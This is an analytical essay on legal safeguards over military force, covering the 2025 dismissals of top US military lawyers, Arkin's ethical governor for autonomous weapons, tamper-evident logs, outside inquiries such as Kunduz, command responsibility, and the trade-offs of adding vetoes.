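In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, and *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reports that the admiral doing the job stayed, though some accounts count three dismissals. Hegseth said he wanted sound constitutional advice, not lawyers who set out to be "roadblocks to anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*.

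Critics saw the removals as an attack on independent legal advice. CNN reported, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that Berger had raised concerns about using the National Guard for immigration enforcement and about mass dismissals of civil servants. Senator Mazie Hirono and others wrote to Hegseth that the removals appeared to break a federal law against interfering with independent advice from the services' top lawyers. Maurer expects junior lawyers to become more cautious about raising legal risks.

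Hegseth later made a broader case, saying in March 2026 that legal offices had grown "bloated" and "duplicative" and kept lawyers away from commanders in the field, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. The concern is legitimate, because a commander with 40 minutes to decide needs one clear answer. But the administration has also moved military lawyers into temporary jobs as immigration judges and civilian prosecutors, where they don't advise commanders in the field. Ioanes (2026) puts the number at roughly 600 in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, while Novelly (2026) writes of "dozens" in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*.

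In May Hegseth created a panel that reports to him to review the military legal system. He had already disbanded an independent panel that reported to Congress. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, said that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers slow battlefield decisions, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). In July the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs announced that he would retire nearly a year early. His departure is weak evidence of pressure because he gave "personal reasons" for it, according to Rutledge's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (2026).

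This shows how little protection the lawyers have, though it doesn't establish that Hegseth dismissed them in order to break the law or that their advice was bad. The statute the senators cited protects legal advice, but whether it also protects the adviser's job is open to dispute. A stronger rule would give senior legal advisers fixed terms and require the minister to send the legislature written reasons for removing one. It would also give soldiers who doubt an order confidential access to a lawyer who represents them.

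### Limits that nobody can lift alone

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is software meant to block unlawful attacks, and it sits between a weapon's planning system and its trigger. It stores each legal rule or rule of engagement as a logical statement, with a plain description and a flag that switches the rule on or off (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, 2009). The governor blocks an attack if it violates a prohibition or if no rule requires it. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release point most likely to destroy the target with the least damage nearby (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018).

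People can overrule the governor, but permitting an attack is harder than stopping one. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a design in which one operator can stop an attack at once. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must enter separate codes to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. They add that it may be wise to leave out the power to permit a blocked attack, so that the system can err only by not firing.

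This would stop a lone operator from committing some crimes, but an immediate superior is a poor choice of second person, because the superior may have given the criminal order. Anyone who can change the flags could switch off a prohibition without an override, so changes to the rules also need two people.

The override logic is also flawed, because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator cancels permission to fire and the governor then withdraws permission as well, the operator's cancellation would count as an order to fire unless the two-person check caught it. An operator's stop command should always prevent firing, whatever the governor decides.

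The governor also depends on what the weapon perceives. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the weapon classifies a situation correctly, since a rule protecting hospitals is useless if the software mistakes one for a barracks. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says that no known governor could assess proportionality. Choosing the least damaging way to hit a target does not establish whether the target is worth the damage.

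Arkin's design also requires the operator to tick a box for each rule that authorises force and type their name to accept responsibility. In a trial, an experimenter posing as a new user received the correct warnings in two scenarios, one based on a 2006 gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery. The trial did not test whether the warnings changed anyone's decision, and people can get used to ticking boxes without reading them.

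### Records and outside investigators

A commander who expects an investigation has a reason to falsify the record. After the My Lai massacre in 1968, the unit claimed 128 enemy dead but only three captured weapons. That discrepancy should have raised suspicion at once. The army began a serious inquiry only a year later, after Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings, wrote to members of Congress and other officials.

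Digital logs can make later changes easy to detect if each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous one. Altering an old entry then breaks the match with the entries after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so a body outside the unit should receive a copy within minutes. The log must cover changes to settings and target lists as well as approvals. Investigators still have to compare it with satellite images, radio traffic and witness accounts, because the codes can't show whether an entry was false when it was made.

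Investigators also need a right of access that the army cannot refuse. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, asked for an inquiry by a fact-finding commission set up under the First Additional Protocol. The commission needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and did not get it. The US military investigated itself, disciplined 16 people and published a redacted report. Many armies would have disclosed less, but outsiders could not check what the report left out.

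A national rule could require an outside inquiry whenever there is credible evidence that an attack killed civilians unexpectedly. The investigators would need security clearance and the power to question witnesses, and the government would need to reply by a set deadline. Without a deadline, a good report may lead to no changes. The independent panel that Hegseth disbanded had delivered a 238-page review, and Military Times could not establish what became of its recommendations.

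### Who can be punished afterwards

Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to control their subordinates. Article 86 of the First Additional Protocol applies when superiors knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes, and civilian superiors who knew or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The United States has joined neither treaty.

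Even this standard is hard for prosecutors to meet. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, for crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, largely because they rejected the finding that he had failed to take all reasonable measures.

Autonomous weapons add another obstacle, because command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate and a machine cannot commit one. The operator may not have committed one either. Unless a provision says otherwise, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and a factual mistake is a defence if it means the person lacked them. An operator who sincerely believed the software's label "army truck" did not intend to attack a school bus. The Kunduz investigators used similar reasoning about an attack that involved no autonomous weapon. They concluded there had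 been no war crime because the crew did not know they were firing at a hospital.

Trusting a machine does not always excuse its operator. An operator who saw children on the screen and approved the attack anyway knew enough to be guilty. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard might cover a commander who ignored tests showing that the weapon often mistook buses for trucks. The International Criminal Court has generally read its own rule on intent to require more than recklessness.

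National law can narrow the gap by making it an offence to approve an attack without doing the required checks. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the officer skipped the checks, not that the officer knew the target was civilian. The offence should not apply to an officer who lacked the time or information to do the checks.

### What each extra veto costs

Every safeguard that can block a bad attack can also block a justified one. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of justified attacks, independently of the others. Requiring two approvals then blocks almost 10 per cent of justified attacks, and requiring five blocks about 23 per cent. Approvals also take time. If two reviewers work one after the other and each needs 20 seconds, they take 40 seconds, which is too long for a ship's crew that has 30 seconds to decide about a missile.

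American nuclear planners call their version of this dilemma the "always/never" rule, which requires that a weapon always work when the president orders its use and never at any other time. DiNapoli recounts that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in 2020 that some systems should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could happen "at the speed of relevance". His argument is strong for missile defence but much weaker for a target list that analysts have compiled over weeks, where a second review adds little delay.

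An obstructive official is harder to deal with than a slow one. An officer may refuse sound attacks out of fear, rivalry or sympathy for the enemy, and each added veto gives such a person another opportunity. Requiring written reasons for refusals helps, and so does letting the commander resubmit a refused attack once, to a different pair who can read the first refusal. But resubmission also lets more bad attacks through. If each pair misses about 5 per cent of them and the pairs err independently, one resubmission raises the proportion approved to about 10 per cent. Unlimited resubmissions would let a commander keep asking until somebody agreed.

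The rules for stopping an attack should depend on the weapon. Anyone supervising a loitering munition should be able to call it off alone, because the result is usually just a missed target. But one person who switches off a ship's gun while missiles are approaching may get the whole crew killed. The gun still needs a switch that stops it at once, in case it has locked onto an airliner, but the captain should be able to reverse the stop immediately, and the log should record both decisions.
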